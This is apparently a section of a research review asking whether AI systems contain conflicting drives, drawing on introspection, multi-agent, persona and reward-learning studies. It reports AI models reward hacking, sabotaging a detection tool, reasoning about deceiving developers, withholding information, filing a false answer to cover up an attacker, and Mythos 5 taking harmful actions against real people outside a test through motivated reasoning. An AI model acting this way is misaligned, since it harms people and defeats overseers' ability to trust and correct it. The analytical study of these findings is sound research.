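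### Can a model detect its own state?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspection. The description must be accurate and must change if the state changes, and the model must not infer it from its own earlier text. The model must also represent the state as its own. It does not meet this condition if it completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because it was already disposed to write that word.

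To test whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activity, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when the prompt mentioned a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. Adding the difference to the residual stream injects the concept of bread. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

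Some of the failures look more like a split brain. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it had detected anything.

Detecting an injection is also different from identifying it. When Lindsey injected strong random patterns, the model claimed to notice something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no clear pattern. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), scores detection and identification separately.

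Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles studies of choice blindness, in which people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

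The model seems to check something like a record of what it was about to say, and an experimenter can falsify that record. Its claim that it meant to say "bread" depends on its internal state, but it makes up its reason for saying so. Unlike Gazzaniga's interpreter, the model has some access to the causes it is explaining, but that access is unreliable.

Training can improve that access. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two GPT-4o models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes of the options. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their accuracy. The models in both experiments are now more than a year old, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about the best current models.

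### Copies that know different things

Ten running copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own context, meaning the text it is currently working from. A fact that one copy reads in a document is unavailable to the others until that copy sends it to them. Split-brain patients have a similar information gap between their hemispheres, but unlike the hemispheres, the copies can send each other whole sentences.

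Language model agents often communicate badly with each other. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a test borrowed from social psychology. In one task, four agents must choose which of three destinations to evacuate people to. All four know facts that favour two of the destinations, but the bridge to one is about to become dangerous and the tunnel to the other is unsafe. Two agents each know half of the reason for the danger at the bridge, and the other two each know half of the reason the tunnel is unsafe. The agents must combine what they know to see that the third destination is best, and nobody tells them that their information differs.

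Li and colleagues compared people with copies of GPT-4.1 on three such tasks:

| Share of correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Partial information, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the information from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents that each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of them. Li and colleagues had selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 failed them with partial information and solved them with all of it. This guaranteed a gap before discussion, but discussion could still have closed it. Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The agents settled on what they all knew and did not ask what the others might know. Larger groups did worse, while a simple set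 of rules for communicating helped considerably.

In other cases, agents actively exchange information but fail to combine it, as *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports from 1,620 experiments. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that agents could use facts once someone had mentioned them. The difficulty may depend on how much information they have to combine.

Messages can also leave out something essential, which *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes from failing to send evidence and from misusing it on arrival. For example, suppose two agents start out thinking that a server is as likely as not to have failed, and each then reports a probability of 60%. If they saw independent evidence, the combined probability is:

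0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

If they read the same log, it is still 0.60. An agent that receives only the two probabilities can't tell which is right.

Copies of a model share weights, so they may also make the same mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates between agents. Teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to recover from an error. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such teams coordinate easily but miss the same errors. Letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

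### Poor communication or conflicting goals?

Multi-agent systems can fail without any agent working against the others. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven widely used systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, none of which was a conflict of goals. Their broad category "inter-agent misalignment" covers failures such as ignoring another agent's message or not asking for clarification.

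Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish agents that can't cooperate from agents that won't. Ten copies of one model held 100 pieces of information between them, and each task required four. A public list showed which copies had which pieces. Copies could request and send pieces for free, and they kept any piece they sent. They were told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

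The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the copies had to decide whether to send what the others needed. With automatic sending, they had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
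| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly once it no longer had to send anything, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that it had been withholding information.

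The o3-mini results cast some doubt on this method. In normal play, o3-mini sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests, which doesn't look like withholding, but its score fell by two-thirds when the requests became automatic. Perhaps it handled large numbers of requests poorly. GPT-5-mini is more likely to be withholding, since it fulfilled only 45% of requests even in normal play.

The models' private reasoning often included strategic reasons for not helping, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. Paying the sender a small bonus for each piece sent helped the models that seemed to withhold, as we would expect if each copy was acting to raise its own revenue, though the bonus may simply have drawn attention to sending.

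These copies had identical weights, so if they were competing, their situation caused it. The game counted each copy's revenue separately, which gave them something to compete over. A split-brain patient's hemispheres, by contrast, both depend on the same body being fed.

Goals conflict more clearly when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In cooperative legal work, a lead agent reported that documents were "not provided" without ever contacting the agents that had them. In a security task, one agent had private instructions to cover up which computer an attacker had used. Another agent sent it proof of the correct computer, but it still filed a false answer.

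More information would have corrected the legal report but did not correct the security report. This difference helps tell the two kinds of failure apart, although Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that the messages alone may not be enough. Without checking the logs, a reader can't distinguish an honest mistake about a missing document from a lie.

The goal of the cover-up came from the agent's instructions. Similarly, models playing buyers in simulated markets colluded only when a prompt encouraged it. Given that prompt, some colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused.

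### How a narrow lesson changes a persona

A persona is a consistent character that a language model produces, such as its default assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed how easily this character can change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they trained models a little further on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic or harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

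The broader misbehavior did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The second comparison matters more because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the kind of character who would write it was different. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program probably has other bad habits, while a teacher demonstrating one probably does not.

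OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for features inside GPT-4o that could produce emergent misalignment. In pretraining text, the most effective one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a new character to play. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character rather than a single trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes internal counterparts for individual traits as well.

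In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for the Assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in the misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal, so the training had evidently not erased the Assistant.

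Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This recalls the sociocognitive model of dissociative identity disorder, in which patients may get the idea of separate identities from films and books. But the search shows what the features respond to, not where the features came from. To test whether they came from such stories, researchers could remove the stories from the pretraining text and see whether the same persona still formed.

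### Personas and identity states

Suppose a user tells the Assistant a door code, then asks it to become a pirate who remembers nothing of the conversation. The pirate may write that he has never heard of any code, but the code is still in the context, where the model's attention heads can access it. To check whether the code still affects the pirate's answers, researchers could use probabilities much as Huntjens and colleagues used response times. They could measure whether the model, while playing the pirate, gives the right code a higher probability than other numbers.

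Starting a new conversation would remove the code for both the pirate and the Assistant, so a language model's memory is divided between conversations, not between personas. The experiments on dissociative identity disorder also found that information passes between identities, although patients sincerely report that it doesn't. However, the pirate's denial doesn't need to be explained by avoidance or distress, because the user asked for it.

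Personas and identity states also have different triggers. Patients in the experiments switched identity on request, and many report that they switch without meaning to. A model, too, can change character on request or without anyone intending it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to one direction in a model's internal activity. If a is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the model's current internal state, its position along the axis is:

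position = h · a

A model's position on the Assistant axis is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. Some prompts push the model away from the Assistant end of the axis, and it can also drift away in certain natural conversations. Because the position can take any value, a model can be slightly out of character, whereas patients with dissociated identities usually describe them as distinct.

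Emergent misalignment is a poorer match for switching between identities. It is more like a lasting change in a person's character, because the extra training changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation until someone reverses it.

The evidence that personas control behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that identity states do. Researchers can strengthen a persona feature and watch the model's answers change, but nobody can do that to an identity state. However, these experiments only show one character replacing another, which is different from two characters competing for control. For two personas to be separate agents, one would have to pursue its own goal while the other was writing.

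Models can keep some activity out of their text. When Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, activity representing aquariums appeared inside the model but faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the words. Here, though, the model was following an instruction. To find a hidden rival to the Assistant, researchers could look for toxic persona features that are active while the Assistant does harmless work. They would then have to show that this activity steers the work towards a harmful end, and that it continues to do so by another route when they block the first.

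### Agent, role or region of behaviour?

*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities". For example, a model that has started to slip security flaws into code is also more likely to give cruel advice. This definition is useful for prediction and doesn't require the persona to have goals.

Marks and colleagues go further and treat the Assistant as something like a character in a story, which raises the question of whether whatever plays the character has aims of its own. *The persona selection model* describes it as a simulation engine that only tries to produce what the character would probably do, and does not "puppet" the Assistant for its own ends. The researchers are unsure how completely this explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

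A language model playing a role may still pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system would change its plan if its actions had different effects. If it passes, the agent is the model together with its context. The persona describes how that system tends to behave and which goals it is currently pursuing.

By this standard, the helpful Assistant and the pirate in one conversation are a single system behaving differently at different times. Yadav's ten copies of o3 had the same default persona, but they come closer to being separate agents because each had its own information and revenue.

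## Do agents that plan or learn from reward develop conflicting drives?

A designer could create competition inside one agent by giving each part its own reward, much as Yadav and colleagues gave each copy of o3 its own revenue in their game. It is less clear whether an agent that learns from a single reward, or plans towards a single goal, can develop competing drives that nobody designed.

### A learner and its hard-wired teacher

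Steven Byrnes theorizes that the brain has a steering part that trains a learning part. In his theory, the learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and gradually builds a model of the world. Evolution has mostly fixed the steering part, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part supplies the signals that determine what is worth learning.

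The steering part has to react to thoughts that involve concepts it lacks. In an example from the magazine Asterisk, a scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone he admires will feel ashamed, even though the steering part has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as tears or goosebumps, from the learning part's current thought. When a plan comes to mind, the assessors predict how the steering part would react to it. The steering part combines these predictions with its own information about the body and rates the plan as good or bad. If the rating is good, the plan persists and can start to control the muscles. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

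Byrnes thinks this conflict is between two drives that affect the same rating, not between reason and instinct. In his example, someone is on hunger strike for freedom. Her desire to eat comes from an innate drive, but so, ultimately, does her desire for freedom, perhaps through pride in how others see her. The steering part lacks the understanding of the world it would need to plan against her, and the learning part can't pursue a plan that the steering part rates as bad.

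Competing drives don't influence planning equally. A hunger striker might ask friends to keep food out of the room, but her hunger is unlikely to make her plan carefully to end the strike. Byrnes thinks this is because making plans about oneself involves thinking of oneself as others would, which brings in social drives such as pride.

Asterisk presents the theory sympathetically but describes its details as far from validated. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Both facts fit a brain with many specialised teaching signals, though other theories that include many innate drives would predict much the same. Developers don't train language models this way, so the theory mainly concerns AI systems people might build later.

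### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built conflict in more directly in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the squares next to it. It had four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Each level fell slightly with every step, so an agent that stayed beside one resource would run short of the others.

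The researchers compared two designs. In the first, a single network learned from one reward, which was the amount by which the agent's total need fell:

total need = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Each d is the distance of one level from 5. Suppose food is 2 short, water is 1 short and the other levels are at 5. The total need is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1. If the agent eats until food is 1 short, the need falls to √2, or about 1.4, and the reward is the difference, 2.7. The fourth power makes the largest shortage count most.

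In the second design, each need had its own smaller network, which earned reward only for that need. Every network scored every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total. With two needs and invented scores, a choice might look like this:

| Learner | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

When the agent goes left, the water learner has to go along, so it learns what is there, which it would not have explored by itself. Dulberg and colleagues think this is why the agent with four learners needed so little random exploration. The single learner did better when its random moves at the start tapered off more gradually. With almost no random moves, the four learners did at least as well as the best single learner.

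The four learners also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had seen before. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the four learners kept them steady. Both agents had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the researchers used the discount factor that suited the single learner best, so these choices did not favour the four learners.

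The group's fuller paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments. It also reports that the design with one learner per need still worked well as the number of needs increased. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes these learners as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action.

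The four learners are closer to separate controllers than to separate agents. Each has its own teaching signal and could control the body on its own. But all four receive the same information, and a fixed rule adds up their scores, so no learner can act without the others' scores being counted.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars pointed out a drawback of this design in 2003. In ordinary Q-learning, the method used here, each learner scores a move as if that learner will choose every later move. The food learner may give "left" a 5 on the assumption that the agent will continue all the way to the food, even when the water learner's scores are about to turn it round. Adding up such scores can lead to worse choices than a single well-trained learner would make. In Dulberg and colleagues' simulations, the benefits evidently outweighed this drawback, so conflict between parts can help an agent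 meet its needs overall.

### Two goals from one reward

Conflict can also appear without anyone designing it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. The researchers then tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose between the paths to the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner.

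Three measures of distance predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for path length.

They also changed the two influences separately. They recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference as a "cheese vector". They made a similar vector for the corner, then added or subtracted each one while the network was choosing:

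| Change to the network's activity | Effect on its choice |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. Raising just one of the network's 32,768 activity values at that stage, in a channel that tracked the cheese, also often sent the network to a new place.

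The conflict arose from training, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward, so nothing taught the network which mattered more. The two tendencies favored different actions only when the cheese was moved, much as a habit and a plan may favor the same action until a reward loses its value.

The interventions are good evidence that the two influences are partly separable. But each worked in only one direction, and the researchers concluded that they had not found all of the cheese-seeking circuits. Both influences feed into one choice of the next step, so competing signals are enough to explain the results. The network is also small and several years old, and it learned from images of mazes, not text.

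### A planner that nobody designed

An agent trained without a world model may still plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from reward, and its designers gave it no world model or search procedure.

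The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one classifier predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

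The paths changed as the network computed. In some examples, they grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target, several at a time. In another, the network began with a short route, dropped it when it proved impossible and formed a longer one. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly, so the plans helped cause its moves.

Much of the evidence about how the plans form comes from selected examples in one network, whose memory has the same layout as the board. Still, the study shows why it is risky to infer how an agent chooses from how it was trained. The short and long routes did compete, in a sense, but both were ways to solve the same puzzle. An agent doesn't have conflicting drives just because it considers several plans and rejects all but one.

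### Shards and protective parts

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had proposed a general theory of such tendencies with Quintin Pope in 2022. According to shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those computations become active again in similar situations. A shard is a group of these computations that push towards the same kind of outcome. A baby who gets juice after reaching for a pouch may develop a shard that becomes active when she sees a pouch and makes her more likely to reach for it. Once she learns to plan, the shard can also influence which plans she considers.

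The maze network fits this theory well, because nearby cheese seemed to activate the tendency to pursue it. But the theory gives no precise way to count shards or to judge how strong one must be to matter. The maze results would also fit a single process that gives some weight to cheese and some to the corner. To support shards over a single process, researchers would need to predict which tendencies a given course of training will produce, and then find them.

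Kaj Sotala's series of essays on multi-agent models of mind starts from people's accounts of their inner conflicts and draws partly on Internal Family Systems, a kind of psychotherapy that treats a person as a collection of parts. Some parts hold painful memories. Others, called managers, try to prevent anything that might bring the memories back. When the pain breaks through anyway, parts called firefighters take drastic action, such as heavy drinking.

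Sotala explains these parts with an imaginary robot that must avoid repeating disasters. It records each disaster and what came before it. One mechanism keeps it away from anything similar, and another takes over in an emergency. Neither mechanism needs to be a little person. A simple mechanism would fail the test of finding a new route when someone blocks the usual one. The robot makes it plausible that natural selection could produce such parts, but it doesn't show that people have them. A patient's report of an inner manager is weak evidence for one, because people easily misreport the causes of what they do.

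### A committee that can't decide

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a more abstract reason to expect divided agents. A delivery robot could have two subagents, one that wants battery charge and one that wants completed deliveries. The robot changes its situation only if at least one subagent gains and neither loses. If it has 8 units of charge and 2 completed deliveries, the charge subagent vetoes a change to 3 units of charge and 6 deliveries. If it starts with 3 units of charge and 6 deliveries instead, the delivery subagent vetoes the reverse change.

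The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor counts them as equal. Suppose the first situation improves slightly, to 9 units of charge and 2 deliveries. The robot prefers this to the original, but it still won't give up the second situation for it. If the robot had been indifferent between the original two, it would now prefer the improved one to both. No single score for each option can therefore reproduce the robot's choices.

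Nobody can exploit this robot by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, because it rejects any trade that would make either subagent worse off. It is a counterexample to what economists often argue, that an agent without such a score can be exploited in this way. Wentworth concluded that a committee can be a sensible model of agents, including people, that don't maximise any one quantity.

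Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued the other side in *Why Not Subagents?*. Suppose that tomorrow the robot will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. With one, it would lose 1 unit of charge and gain 5 deliveries. With the other, it would lose 1 delivery and gain 5 units of charge. A committee with vetoes refuses both. But if the subagents agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 units of what it values, so both should want the agreement. Under the agreement, the robot behaves as if it valued a unit of charge and a delivery equally, at least for these offers. More agreements of this kind would fill in more of the missing preferences, until the robot acted like an agent with a single goal.

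The argument depends on whether the subagents can keep their agreement. The charge subagent has reason to veto the first offer when it arrives, so it must be unable to back out. Ainslie's successive selves have the same trouble keeping agreements, since today's smoker can't force tomorrow's to abstain. The subagents also have to foresee the offers. Elliott Thornley further objects that the threat of exploitation does not force an agent to complete its preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by remembering which options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

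Even if the subagents did unite, they might not pursue what the person would value on reflection. *Selection processes for subagents* raises this doubt about the brain. If all its hypothetical subagents were made more intelligent and better at communicating, they might strike bargains with each other and still not produce something that pursues those values.

All this assumes that an agent contains subagents. To look for such a committee in an AI agent, researchers could test whether it refuses to trade either of two options for the other, and still refuses after one is slightly improved. An agent that simply dislikes change would also refuse, so they would need to check that it will trade the original option for the improved version.

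### Wireheading and reward hacking

An agent that takes control of its own reward signal, instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage, is wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. It sounds like addiction, but consider a cleaning robot that can predict the results of two plans:

| Plan | Reading on its reward counter | Rooms clean |
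|---|---|---|
| Clean the rooms | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the counter | 1,000 | 0 |

A robot that plans and values the reading on the counter will alter the counter. This conflicts with its designer's goal of clean rooms, but the robot has no internal conflict, because it has one goal, predicts the results correctly and acts on its prediction. A person with an addiction, by contrast, may sincerely want to stop, and she still has her other goals when she takes the drug.

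A planner that values clean rooms will not tamper with the counter, even though it can predict that tampering would make the counter read 1,000. Similarly, someone can believe that heroin would feel wonderful and still decide not to try it, because she judges the plan by what she cares about now. Turner has argued that trained agents should often behave this way too, because reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it and need not make the agent value reward itself.

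An agent that learns without planning won't foresee the benefit of altering the counter. But if it happens to alter the counter once, the huge reward will make it more likely to do so again. This is closer to addiction as Redish modelled it, in which a false signal inflates a stored value. The agent would be acting against its own goals only if it also had another goal that the tampering defeated.

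Reward hacking is more common and doesn't require access to the reward signal. If a program rewards a model for code that passes tests, the model can earn the reward by making the tests report success whatever the code does. The signal works as designed, but it measures the reported test results rather than whether the code works.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reward on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to deceive its developers. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage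 the work about 12% of the time.

Two further results are relevant to whether the model was divided. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The "educational" label had a similar effect on models trained to write insecure code.

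The model's good behaviour in one setting and bad behaviour in another need not have come from competing drives. Safety training had taught the model how to behave in conversations, but that training had not fully carried over to other tasks. To establish a conflict, researchers would have to show that the tendency to behave well was active during the sabotage but was outweighed by a competing one.

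### Why inconsistency is not conflict

If subagents do tend to unite, we might expect more capable agents to behave more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10:

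| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The researchers call the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for programming tasks they recorded which tests each solution passed.

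The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, a comparison that accounts for hard questions taking more reasoning. About as many of the longer attempts were right. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

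Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from 2025 models on tasks that mostly have a single correct result. An agent with a stable bad goal might pursue it in a different way each time, and a measure based only on the individual steps would count this as variance.

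The measure can't show whether a model contains conflicting drives, because behaviour can vary without any internal conflict, as the roll of a die does. A strong conflict can also produce very consistent behaviour. If two answers have scores of 10 and 7, both influences are strong, yet the model gives the first answer 95% of the time. If both answers have a score of 0.1, the influences are weak, yet the model is split evenly. Variance depends on the gap between the scores, not their size. The model that worked out 24 but repeatedly wrote 48 was fairly consistent, and its error is a much better example of competing influences than most of the errors in this study.

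### Judging one way and acting another

In July 2026, during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people outside the test. The model had described its targets as simulated. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether the model would have stopped if it had known its targets were real.

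On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's output usually described going ahead as harmful and outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

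Six of the seven models the researchers compared often went ahead in situations where, when asked, the models said that going ahead would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

This resembles weakness of will, except that a weak-willed person acts against a judgement she holds at the time, whereas here the judgement and the action came from different runs. When a model went ahead, it reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In many cases, the model may never have formed the judgement it seemed to act against.

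People can show the same kind of gap. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. Answering a letter about policy is different from facing a polite couple at the desk, and different people may have done each. Presumably, few of the clerks had to overcome a conviction that they should refuse.

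Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the models, that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They lacked the information about training needed to check this. Mythos 5's response to the instruction not to attack fits the explanation. It obeyed in 22 of 25 runs, so it evidently could hold back when the summary told it to, but it often failed to conclude from the facts that it should.

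In some runs, Mythos 5 did consider that it might cause harm, but dismissed the possibility with a bad argument. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the target was an AI, although a person who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is a tendency to complete the task.

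A smoker who decides that a cigarette at a wedding doesn't count is reasoning in much the same way. As in Henden's account of weakness of will, neither case requires a second mind. A strong tendency to finish tasks could bias a model's reasoning without being a separate agent or containing information that the rest of the model lacks.

The evidence therefore favours the explanation that the models' answers depend on context, with biased reasoning in some runs, over the explanation that a competing drive overrides their judgement. This evidence comes from simulated security tasks and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. Later Anthropic models misbehaved less in a broader set of 100 scenarios, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much they had improved.

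Researchers could test whether the model acts against its own judgement by asking it about harm in the middle of the task, leaving its answer in the context and letting it continue. If it stopped, the earlier problem was probably that it had not considered whether it was doing harm. If it wrote that the next step would hurt a real person, offered no excuse and took the step anyway, it would be fair to call it weak-willed, though it could still be a single agent.
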